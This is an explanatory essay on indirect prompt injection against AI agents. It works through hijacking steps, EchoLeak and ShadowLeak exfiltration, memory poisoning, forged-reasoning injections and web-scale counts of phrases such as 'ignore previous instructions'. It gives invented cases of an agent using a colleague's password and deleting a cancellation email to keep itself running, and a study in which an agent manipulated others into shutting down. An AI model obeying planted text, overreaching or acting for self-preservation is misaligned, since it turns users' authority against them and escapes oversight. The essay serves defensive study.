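# Prompt injection and what the tool-versus-agent debate did not foresee

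## The claim and the terms it depends on

Prompt injection is an attack on software that has a language model at its core. The attacker puts instructions somewhere the model will read them, and the model follows them, although the people it works for asked for nothing of the kind. The attack is older than AI agents. Agents raise the stakes, as the Frontier Model Forum, in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), pointed out, because a model that can send email or change files may turn a stranger's sentence into an act. (The Forum is an industry body of AI developers.)

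From 2011 onward, people who worried about advanced AI disagreed over whether to build it as a "tool", which gives advice and leaves the acting to humans, or as an "agent", which acts. They thought the danger of agents lay mainly in the goals an agent would have, whereas in prompt injection the danger comes from text that someone else wrote. This suggests two claims, that hijacking by outsiders has been the most widespread risk of agents in practice and that people in the debate did not foresee it. Both claims depend on words that people use loosely.

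### What an agent reads and whom it serves

"AI agent" has no settled definition. The Frontier Model Forum's working definition is a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. "Language-model agent" is a narrower term for a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a shell (a computer's command line), so that its outputs become actions.

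OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes the loop. A developer gives the model a list of tools and explains what each one does and how to call it. The model writes a message addressed to one of them, such as a request that the browser open a page. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the conversation as a new message. The model then runs again on the longer conversation, and the process repeats until it produces a message that ends its turn. The model itself only produces text, and the program around it operates the mailbox or the browser by treating some of that text as commands.

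At each step, the model works only from its context, the single sequence of text it reads before producing its next output. For an agent that does office work for a small translation bureau, the context might open with instructions from the company that built the product and a list of tools. These might be followed by one line from the bureau's owner asking it to pay this week's invoices, then the model's own earlier messages, a dozen emails, and the invoices attached to them. OpenAI tags each message with a role (system, developer, user, assistant or tool) that records its source. But the owner wrote only one line of this context, and people she has never met may have written most of the rest.

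She is one of the agent's principals, the people or organizations whose instructions it is supposed to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the equivalent document for its Claude models, lists three kinds: Anthropic itself, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products. Other people's interests may still count. If Claude negotiates on a user's behalf, it should be honest with the other side, but it doesn't take instructions from them. One instance of Claude can also be a principal for others. When it assigns them work, it acts as their operator or user, and it treats whatever they send back only as information.

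Untrusted content is text the agent reads during its work that no principal wrote or vouched for. A principal can give authority to text she did not write by vouching for it. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature normally expects it to obey the project's README file, and OpenAI tells its models to do so. But in another of OpenAI's examples, a user tells the assistant to follow the security page on a company wiki, and an attacker has added instructions to that page. The user vouched for the IT department's procedures, not the attacker's additions, so the additions are untrusted content even though they are on a page she named.

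Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions in an email or a search result as information, never as commands it must follow. OpenAI ranks every source of instructions and puts tool outputs, attachments and quoted text at the bottom, with no authority unless a principal grants them some. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" its document. An agent may still obey an email that has no authority over it.

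### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

Security writers divide prompt injection by the route the instructions take. In direct injection, as the Frontier Model Forum uses the term, the user types in malicious text to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the malicious text is in a web page, document or tool output that the system retrieves. The Forum's example is an email from an unknown sender, with hidden instructions for the recipient's mail agent to forward sensitive messages to the attacker. The claim about agents concerns indirect injection, so from here on "prompt injection" alone means the indirect kind. Hijacking is a prompt injection that succeeds in making the agent act on the outsider's instruction.

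Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, objected to this. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by their target. He defines a jailbreak as an attempt to get past the safety filters inside the model, and prompt injection as an attack on an application that is built on the model and combines a developer's trusted text with untrusted text.

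Direct injection sits awkwardly between them. In an example from OpenAI, a customer tells a car dealer's chatbot to ignore its instructions and sell him a car for one dollar. On Willison's definition this is injection, because the customer is attacking the dealer's application rather than the model's safety filters. But he also resembles a jailbreaker, because he is the user and he is breaking the rules. In indirect injection the user is usually the victim, as when she asks for a summary of her mail and the injection lets a stranger read it.

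In its work on training models to rank instructions by trust, OpenAI traces forbidden requests, attempts to extract private information and injected web text to the same root cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. Grouping them this way is useful for training a better model, but it is a poor way to count harm because it treats a teenager who gets a rude poem out of a chatbot the same as a thief who empties someone's inbox.

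### The tool-versus-agent debate in brief

The debate's standard definitions come from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of a nonprofit that worked on AI risk. Holden Karnofsky wrote it when he was helping to run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In his definitions, a tool AI and an agent AI both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a fixed body of data D. An agent AI then executes A. A tool AI displays A in a form people can understand, along with its likely effects and the alternatives, without executing it. His model for a tool was Google Maps, which shows a route but doesn't drive the car. Karnofsky thought a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that a machine able to plan and explain at that level would have hidden dangers,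 and Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents* (2012), judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent. Gwern Branwen later argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents would beat tools both commercially and in intelligence, so a world with only tools would not last.

Two words in this debate, "tool" and "agent", can confuse readers who know them from current software. The "tools" that a language-model agent calls are browsers and mail programs, which have nothing to do with tool AI. The meaning of "agent" has also shifted. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) observed that studies of superintelligence had typically assumed a rational, utility-directed agent, meaning one that picks its actions to maximize some measure of value. A language-model agent clearly fits the second half of Karnofsky's definition, since it executes actions. It fits the first half much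 less clearly, because its developers do not write a parameter P into it for the whole system to maximize.

### Different ways for an agent to do harm

Back to the translation bureau, where the owner has asked her agent to pay the week's invoices. All the cases below are invented.

One invoice contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, for any AI system that reads it to send the bureau's client list to an outside address before paying. The agent sends the list, which is hijacking because an outsider wanted this done and the bureau did not.

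An agent can also go wrong without anyone interfering. If two suppliers have nearly the same name, for example, it can pay the wrong one. This is a plain mistake, because the agent was doing what the owner asked but did it badly. Misunderstandings count as mistakes too, such as OpenAI's example of an assistant that is told "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file.

In a third version, large payments need the approval of the owner's business partner, who is on holiday. The agent finds his password in an old email, logs in as him and approves the payments. Every invoice gets paid, as the owner wanted, but she never authorized this method and would have forbidden it if asked. This is called overreach. OpenAI's rule against it is that an agent and its user should share a "scope of autonomy", an understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when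 it must stop to ask. The agent may not leave that scope even when doing so would seem to serve the user.

Now suppose that, while sorting the mail, the agent finds a message saying the owner plans to cancel the service, and deletes it to keep itself running. Deleting the message did not help with the invoices. The agent has a misaligned goal, meaning an aim of its own that conflicts with what its principals want. OpenAI forbids its models to adopt self-preservation, escape from shutdown or the hoarding of resources as ends in themselves. Of the four causes, this is the closest to what people feared in the older debate.

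In the fifth case, the owner tells the agent to send forged invoices to other firms' customers, and it does. This harms people, but the agent has not failed its principal, who misused it. It is fair to blame the developer for an agent that agrees to commit fraud, but that is a different complaint from saying the agent failed its principal. The Frontier Model Forum likewise treats attackers' use of agents as weapons separately from the security of agents in honest use.

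These cases differ in whose aim the harmful act served, and the act alone often doesn't reveal that. An approval from the absent partner's account looks the same in the bank's log whether the agent was overreaching or obeying a line in somebody's invoice. An investigator would need the agent's context to tell the difference. Some cases will remain unclear even then. An invoice with false bank details contains no instruction to the agent beyond the ordinary request for payment, and it would fool a human bookkeeper in the same way. That seems more like ordinary fraud leading to a mistake than like prompt injection, though a reasonable person could classify it differently.

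Published categories also combine cases that these distinctions separate. OpenAI lists an assistant that obeys malicious text hidden in a website under "misaligned goals", next to one that misunderstood its task. The Frontier Model Forum uses "misaligned agent actions" whether the cause is an attacker's input or accumulated errors. This grouping is reasonable for designing safeguards, since a confirmation step before a payment may catch all of these cases. But if a hijacked mail agent counts as an agent with misaligned goals, then every hijacking confirms the old fear about agents' goals, and we can't ask whether the people who held that fear failed to foresee anything.

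### The two claims

The empirical claim is this: *of the risks of language-model agents that have become real, hijacking is the most widespread.* The historical claim: *the tool-versus-agent debate failed to foresee it.*

"Widespread" is the weak point of the first. It could refer to exposed systems, attempts, successful hijackings or damage, and these measures can differ greatly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a million mail agents work for a year and all of them read messages from strangers. Attackers send injected emails to 200,000 of them, and 500 obey, at a total cost of $1 million. Another 40,000 make mistakes that somebody has to repair at $50 each, for a total of $2 million. One agent oversteps its task and wipes out a company's customer records, which costs $10 million. Hijacking is then widespread if we count exposed systems or attempts, a distant second to mistakes if we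 count incidents, and last of the three if we count money. Other figures that look just as plausible would reverse the order.

Two of the four measures, exposure and attempts, cannot support a ranking. Every agent that acts can make a mistake, but outsiders can hijack only agents that read untrusted content, so mistakes can never rank below hijacking on exposure. Exposure is also not the same as realized risk, since a researcher who hijacks a product to prove it is possible shows that the product is open to attack but harms nobody. Hijacking always ranks first on attempts, because nobody attempts a mistake. Attempts are still useful to measure because they show whether criminals think hijacking is worth their time.

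Only successful hijackings and damage remain as measures for comparing hijacking with the other causes, and they are the hardest to observe. An owner soon notices missing files but may never learn that a copy of her client list went to a stranger, so a count of known cases could understate hijacking relative to mistakes. A ranking by damage can depend on a single very large loss and change with the next one.

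Participants in the debate foresaw prompt injection, in the sense used here, if they treated the material an agent takes in as a way for an outsider to turn the agent against the people it serves. It would be unfair to require more detail, since nobody writing in 2012 could have described white text in an invoice taking over a language model. Even a passing mention of the general risk in the debate would count against the historical claim, but a warning from a computer-security researcher who took no part would not, though it would make the omission harder to excuse.

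## How text from a stranger takes over an agent

The owner of the translation bureau has a second agent, also fictional, that handles her mail. It can search her mailbox and read and send messages. The company that sells the agent wrote its system prompt, the standing instructions that open every context. In it, the company asks the agent to help the owner with her correspondence, be polite to clients, and treat the contents of messages only as information.

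### One hijacking, step by step

On Monday morning the owner asks what came in over the weekend and which client needs an answer first. The model cannot see the mailbox, so its first output is a call to the search tool for everything since Friday evening. Ordinary software runs the search and returns eleven messages, ten from clients and one from a stranger. The stranger's message opens with a question about translating a manual, but further down it has a paragraph in white type meant for whatever assistant handles the mailbox. According to this paragraph, the owner wants her accountant to have copies of all her correspondence about prices. It also gives an address for him and adds that the summary need not mention the copies.

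The software now builds the context for the next step by joining the system prompt, the owner's request, the model's own tool call and the eleven messages end to end in one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Markers between the parts record which text came from the company, the owner or a tool, but the markers are also tokens in that sequence. This software passes on the words but not their colour, so the paragraph in white type, which the owner would never have noticed on her screen, now looks like the rest of the message.

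From this sequence the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the output is complete. In symbols, the whole step is

a ~ p(a | s, u, c)

where a is the model's next output, s the system prompt, u the user's request and c the retrieved content. (The earlier tool call belongs in there too, but it changes nothing in the argument.) The tilde stands for a random draw and the bar for "given". So the next output is a draw from everything the model could produce, with probabilities that depend on all three pieces of text.

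In an ordinary week, the model is almost certain to start writing a summary. The stranger's paragraph makes another output more likely, a call to search the mailbox for price lists. If the model produces this call, the software runs it, because the call is valid and the assistant is allowed to use the tool. The results join the context, and the model's next output is a message to the "accountant" with the price lists attached. The model then writes the summary. The owner reads it, writes to her most urgent client and has no reason to think anything went wrong, but the stranger can now see what she charges everyone else.

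The stranger never had the user's password, and every program did what its makers built it to do. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, did not change, and in a fresh context without his message the assistant would behave normally.

The formula makes it easier to see what went wrong. All three texts stand on the same side of the bar, and p is a single function of all of them. Developers train the model so that commands in s and u move the probabilities a lot and commands in c hardly at all. That is a learned tendency, and nothing in the sequence enforces it while the model runs. Nor can developers simply make the output independent of c, because a summary of the mail has to depend on the mail. They want c to inform the output without directing it, and the formula has no place for that distinction. (In the older theory's utility-directed agent, the goal sits apart from the observations.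 Here the owner's request is one more stretch of text.)

A strong tendency can also fail often enough to matter. Suppose that, even after good training, a message like the stranger's works one time in fifty. If an attacker sends a hundred such messages and their chances of working are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

### How a model tells its sources apart

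The markers affect how a model treats text but don't fully determine it. To find out why, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the models' internal activity. They took ordinary passages of web text and wrapped each one in turn in the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. Then they trained a simple classifier to identify which markers surrounded a passage from the model's internal activity. Since the words were identical each time, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

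The researchers next applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening, using gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights. For the model's own reasoning, correctly marked, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the text was reasoning. When the researchers removed every marker, the average was 83%. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user markers, it was 85% again, and the probability of "user" was 2%. Inside this model, text that sounded like reasoning produced much the same signal whether it was marked as reasoning, marked as user text, or not marked at all.

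Ye and colleagues then tested whether this affects what agents do. They asked agents with shell access to summarize a web page that contained a planted command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded 0–2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded 26% of the time. When they added forged reasoning that imitated the model's own style, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70%. In another test, a different model rewrote such forgeries to remove that style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Across 1,000 conventional injections, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most.

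The rewriting test is the best evidence because it changes the style but not the argument. The last result is a correlation, and some wordings that sound more like a user may also be more persuasive for other reasons. The forgeries were tested on OpenAI models from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about the newest systems. The explanation may well still apply to those systems, since it concerns how models represent their input rather than which tricks they have learned to refuse.

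### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. The day before, Riley Goodside had published examples of the attack using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. He asked it to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was an instruction to ignore the request and output a taunt. GPT-3 produced the taunt, even when Goodside's request warned that the text might contain directions designed to trick it.

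This mattered because developers were building products on GPT-3 by pasting a customer's text onto the end of their own fixed instructions. Three days after Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer anyone who mentioned remote work. Strangers soon got it to tweet that it would overthrow the president if he did not support remote work.

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old attack on databases that use the command language SQL. Suppose a website asks a visitor for his name and pastes his answer into an SQL command that looks up his record. If he types a quotation mark followed by a command of his own, the database treats the quotation mark as the end of the name and runs the rest. He can then read or delete every record. The standard fix is a parameterized query, in which the programmer writes the command with a blank for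 the name, and the program sends the name separately. The database then treats the name as a value to look up, whatever characters it contains.

Willison similarly hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data through separate inputs. One of OpenAI's models already had two inputs, but a reader pointed out that injections in the second still worked. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but not this one. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that separate inputs looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on existing language models.

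Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in how the attacker gets in, since both work because a program mixes an outsider's text with its owner's commands. But the comparison misleads people about the cure, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text it is given. Current defences try to add the distinction between commands and data to a technology that lacks it, and he thinks there's a good chance that none of them will ever fix prompt injection as parameterized queries fixed SQL injection.

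Another difference is that a customer's name should never act as a command, but some of the text an agent retrieves should. The programmer in the previous section's example expected her coding agent to obey the project's README file. That file differs from a stranger's paragraph in whether she would want the agent to obey it, and no punctuation can mark that difference. Even with a perfect barrier between instructions and data, someone would still have to decide which text belongs on each side.

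Researchers are still trying to build a barrier between instructions and data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) reports tests of nine models, none of which had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither careful prompting nor extra training produced a model that separated them reliably and was still highly useful. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a change to the model's architecture that mathematically rotates data tokens, so the same word reaches the model in a different form as data than as an instruction. This improved separation scores. The rotation is closer to a parameterized query than a marker is, but the model still has to learn how to treat the rotated words, so separation is not guaranteed.

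### A program with two sources of authority

David C suggests a different comparison, with an attack that predates the web. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that turns source code into something the machine can run) kept statistics on its own use. To let it save them, the staff gave it permission to write any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file for optional debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

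The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, but the user did not. Hardy explained that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the company and the user, and "had no way to keep them apart". His solution was the capability, a kind of key that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. With capabilities, the compiler would have used the company's key to write the statistics and the user's key to write the debugging output. The user had no key to the billing file, so the debugging output could not have overwritten it.

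The mail assistant is in much the same position as the compiler. The stranger can only send messages to the owner's mailbox, while the assistant can search all of it and write in her name. When the assistant follows instructions in his message, it uses her authority for his purpose. Unlike the comparison with SQL, this one explains why the attack is worth the trouble. The attacker gains the use of permissions that the assistant has and he lacks.

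But Hardy's solution is hard to apply to language models. The compiler's programmer knew whether each line that opened a file served the company or the user, and so could pick the right key. A language model's tool call doesn't show whom it serves. The software can prompt the model to say, but the stranger's paragraph is still in the context and can affect the answer. This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may be able to directly use every tool the model can call, and to put limits in the ordinary software around the model.

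### Planting instructions in pages and mail

In most of the 2022 examples, people typed their attacks directly into a model or its bot. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which the user is innocent and the instructions are in something the model retrieves. They called this indirect prompt injection and built their own assistant to test it, largely before companies had released comparable products. The assistant was a chat program that ran on GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model and had tools to search, open web addresses, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. All the tools returned prepared content, so no real system was at risk.

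In one test, a computer worm written in ordinary prose arrived by email. It made the assistant look up the user's contacts and send them the same email, which would then reach their assistants. In another test, a hijacked assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's mock server each time the user asked for something. The demonstration told the assistant to talk like a pirate, but an attacker could have sent any instructions.

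The team also tested a real product, Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open in a user's browser. They put instructions in comments in the page's code, which browsers don't display. In one session the aim was to learn the user's real name, as a government might want to do with a journalist's source. The attackers' instructions called only for persuasion that would not arouse suspicion, and supplied none of the details of the conversation that followed. Bing Chat answered a question about the weather, asked about plans for tomorrow, moved on to the user's job and pen name, and later offered a link to an exclusive community with a code "generated" from the name he had given.

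Microsoft's Bing Chat closed the session when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it followed the same prompts when they appeared in a web page. The injections also took little skill to write. Many worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left their spelling mistakes in to show this.

Greshake and colleagues showed that the attack was possible across many kinds of application, but did not measure how often it succeeds. They kept their pages on their own machines to avoid endangering anyone, and could not get access to some products they wanted to test, including Microsoft 365 Copilot. Their attack on a code-completion tool worked much less well inside larger programs. They also remarked that futuristic risks such as power-seeking sometimes drove discussions of language-model safety, whereas these attacks were already practical.

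### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product they could not test, turned out to have the flaw. It answers employees' questions by drawing on their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak that material to them just by sending an email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

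*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The email looked like business correspondence and did not mention Copilot, so Microsoft's injection filter let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot's search pulled the email into the context along with confidential material. Copilot then followed the email's instructions and included an image in its answer, with some of the confidential text in the image's web address. The employee's software tried to load the image as it would any other, which sent the address to the attacker and showed the employee at most a broken picture.

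Aim called this a zero-click attack because the victim did not need to open or click anything, though they still had to use Copilot for its normal purpose. According to Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, the discoverers' own account, the attack could reach anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the documents it had fetched. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10. The American government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

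EchoLeak left many businesses exposed, since more than 10,000 had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, but nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft finished repairing its servers in May 2025, before Aim published anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports a Microsoft spokesperson's statement that no customers were affected. This is the vendor's own claim, and victims would hardly have noticed the attack, but there is no evidence against it. Reddy and Gujral present EchoLeak as the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system, which is true only in the sense that Aim's researchers extracted data in their own tests.

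Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman was unusually slow. Microsoft tried a fix in April and found further problems in May. Gruss attributed the underlying fault to agents using trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process", which largely fits the formula.

ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that can browse the web and read a connected Gmail account, had a similar flaw, which its discoverers named ShadowLeak. Hidden text in an email directed the agent to find sensitive messages and send their contents to an attacker's web address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025, again with no public sign of victims.

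### Injections that outlast a session

The hijacking of the mail assistant ends when it starts a fresh context. But many agents keep notes between sessions so that users don't have to repeat themselves. If m stands for those notes, the next session's output is drawn from p(a | s, m, u, c), and m may contain something that a stranger's text caused the agent to write last month. Security researchers call this memory poisoning.

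Greshake and colleagues showed with their mock assistant that an injection can survive a reset. The injection led the assistant to save part of the attack in its notes. After the reset, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up their last conversation. It then read the note and was hijacked again, with no web page or email involved.

Text stored in an agent's memory can mislead the agent without being a command. Forcepoint, a security company, built a travel assistant with long-term memory, and a web page whose hidden text recommended a booking service that did not exist. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* (2026) reports that the assistant stored the recommendation as a useful fact and later recommended the fake service to a user who wanted travel advice. By then the original page was no longer involved. A filter that checked the assistant's memory for commands would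 have found only a plausible statement about a travel company.

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tried a more elaborate version in *Agents of Chaos*, using agents running in OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal assistants. OpenClaw adds several files of standing instructions to the context at every turn. The agent can rewrite those files, so its output can become part of later system prompts. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, persuaded an agent named Ash to write a "constitution" with him for the chat server it managed. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and he later added "holidays" on which Ash was to behave in particular ways.

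Ash refused roughly half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the document, sometimes using what Ash had said in refusing, and Ash eventually complied with every version. It tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, removed people from the server, and passed the link to other agents without being asked. The test was harsher than a careful owner would allow. OpenClaw's makers advise against letting untrusted people talk to an agent at all, and the researcher directly reminded Ash to consult the document. Still, an owner who checked Ash's memory file would have seen only a link.

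### What depends on the agent's powers

An outsider can also steer a model that only reads and answers. David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. The model sends no mail and changes no files, but the wrong person still gets an interview. In tests, Greshake and colleagues got Bing Chat to give false summaries of search results, avoid *The New York Times* as a source, and deny that Einstein won a Nobel Prize. The harm in such cases depends on a person believing the answer, so a suspicious reader may prevent it.

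Copilot could not send email on its own. In the EchoLeak attack, it only looked things up and displayed an answer, as a question-answering program normally does. Displaying the answer leaked the data because other software fetched the image in it without anyone's approval. Leaving the final action to a person offers less protection than it seems to when displaying a result can itself send data out.

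The harm an injected instruction can do depends mostly on the agent's permissions. Khodayari and colleagues (2026), who found thousands of planted instructions on public web pages, point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that an agent able to act on what it reads can take unwanted actions or expose private material, as well as give a biased answer. If the bureau's assistant has only the stranger's message and no tools, the worst he can get is a misleading summary of his own inquiry. If it can search the whole mailbox, the price lists may enter its context, and if it can also send mail, he has a way to get them out. If it can pay invoices too, he may be able to take money from the bureau's account with a message that is hardly any longer.

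## How often prompt injection happens and what harm it has done

There is more evidence that agents are exposed to prompt injection than that anyone attempts it, less evidence that attempts succeed in hijacking agents, and the least that hijackings cause damage. Exposure is hardly in dispute, since most agents have to read email, web pages or outside documents to be of much use. But an exposed agent may work for years without encountering a planted instruction.

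Prompt injection attempts on the public web are relatively easy to count, because anyone who plants an instruction in a page has to leave it where machines can read it, and researchers can usually read it too.

### Instructions planted on public web pages

Khodayari and colleagues made one of the first large counts. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions" and variants made by swapping its verbs and nouns. Their sample covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website).

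More than half of the matches were innocent, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection use the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, judging pages with a shared structure as a group and difficult ones individually. They accepted 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl as instructions meant for a machine. These were on 9,676 pages from just 285 hosts.

The researchers also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages. They found these extra examples by searching for the phrases, so the examples help to show what people write but not how common it is. An estimate of frequency has to use the Common Crawl pages alone, and will still be too low. The phrase list contains known English wordings, so it misses other languages, unusual phrasings and instructions inside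 images. Common Crawl also has few pages from behind a login, and would miss any instruction that a site's owner shows only to AI visitors.

Only 54 templates account for 95% of the planted text. The most common, with 3,504 copies, tells the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Another asks for a story about a given subject, such as a unicorn. About 87% of the instructions are invisible to human visitors, and half are in HTTP headers, the technical lines that a server sends ahead of a page and that browsers don't display. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an instruction then.

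### What the authors of planted text want

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim. One instruction can have several aims, so the figures add up to more than the total.

| Aim | Instructions | Typical wording, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | Return random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
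| Expose AI visitors | 3,096 | If you are an AI, include this word in your reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Forget your task and do this instead |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 | Give a positive review only |
| Steal information | 13 | Reveal your system prompt |

Many sites combine disruption, which the researchers class as offensive, with data protection, which they class as defensive. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,840 had instructions to produce garbage and 1,795 had instructions to protect data, so at least 1,593 had both. The main targets were crawlers and scrapers, programs that copy web pages in bulk. Many of the attackers seem to be site owners who object to having their pages copied.

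The sources of the planted text support the same conclusion. Site operators were responsible for 81% of the instructions in Common Crawl. Another 18% were in material that other people had supplied, such as job postings, and fewer than 2% were in users' comments.

An instruction that fills a scraper's database with nonsense is still prompt injection in the sense used here, because the people running the scraper did not want it. But it harms a company that took the text without asking, which is probably not the danger people have in mind when they call agents unsafe. A notice telling AI developers not to train on a page is hardly an attack. The most dangerous instructions are the 13 attempts to steal information and another 157 instructions to run a command, such as one that deletes a database, which together make up about 1% of the total.

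### How often models obey

To test whether the planted text works, Khodayari and colleagues randomly selected 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarize the pages containing them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML code, the server's full response, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 runs by hand.

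The model followed the planted instructions in 81 runs (1.6%). The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. The closed commercial models followed them in 5 of 800 runs. Converting a page to plain text removes the code that shows a passage was hidden, and the researchers think this is why models followed the instructions more often in plain text. Similarly, when the software dropped the colour from the stranger's white paragraph in the translation bureau's mail, it removed the sign that the paragraph had been hidden.

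The low rates for the other forms make the models look somewhat more resistant than they are. When a model received the server's full response, about a quarter of the runs ended in an error because the page was too long, so the model could not follow the injection. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then followed it.

The models only wrote summaries and had no tools, so the experiment cannot show how many would have sent an email or made a payment. A model may be more careful about money than about a request to answer in German, or it may be less careful halfway through a long task. The planted texts were also crude. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell got agents to obey more than half the time by adding forged reasoning to a plain command. The 1.6% figure applies only to the texts people had written by October 2025, and a competent attacker would do better.

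### What one page in 124,000 means for an agent

Dividing 1.2 billion by 9,676 gives one affected page in about 124,000. An agent that reads n random pages a day, obeying a fraction r of the planted instructions it meets, can therefore expect to obey

n × r / 124,000

of them a day. If n is 1,000, the agent meets an affected page about once in 124 days. With r at 1.6%, it obeys one about every 22 years. With r at 8%, the worst rate in the experiment, it obeys one about every four years.

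These numbers look less reassuring for a million such agents than for one. Together, the million would meet about 8,000 affected pages a day, and about 125 agents would obey the instructions on them. Most of those 125 would do something like give their users random numbers. If the mix of aims stayed the same, only about seven of the 8,000 pages would contain an instruction to hand over secrets.

Real agents don't browse at random, so their exposure depends on which sites they visit. All the affected pages in Common Crawl are on 285 hosts, so an agent that visits one of those sites may encounter dozens of instructions in an afternoon, while most agents never encounter any. The rate is lower on the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher on sites ranked between 100,000 and a million. Rates are also elevated on job listings and shopping sites, even some of the more popular ones. An agent that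 checks the news is therefore probably safer than the average suggests, while one that screens job candidates or compares prices in obscure shops is probably less safe.

The estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who has picked a target, because he doesn't rely on the agent finding his page by chance. If the agent reads its owner's email, he can send the owner a message, and the agent is almost certain to see his instruction. If it searches a large collection of documents instead, he has to make sure the search returns his. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, by Chang, Bao and colleagues, reports that most earlier research skipped this step and that ordinary planted text rarely comes up in response to natural questions. The paper's solution is to write the text in two parts, one that guarantees the search will find it and one that holds the instruction. This takes more work than leaving a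 line in a web page, but the instruction is far more likely to reach the agent.

Khodayari and colleagues scanned Common Crawl for prompt injections, but nobody can scan the world's mailboxes that way. The best count of attempts therefore covers public web pages, where attackers have the least control over who reads their text.

### What Google and the security companies found

In April 2026 Google published a scan of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each hold two to three billion pages. Its researchers searched for known injection phrases, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each suspicious passage belonged on its page, and then reviewed the results by hand. They found many pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the assistant's tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, which Google considered benign. Others wanted assistants to promote their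 business, and some tried to trap assistants on a page that never finishes loading.

Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and several pages with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individuals. Security researchers had published working methods for extracting data in 2025, but Google saw no significant use of them.

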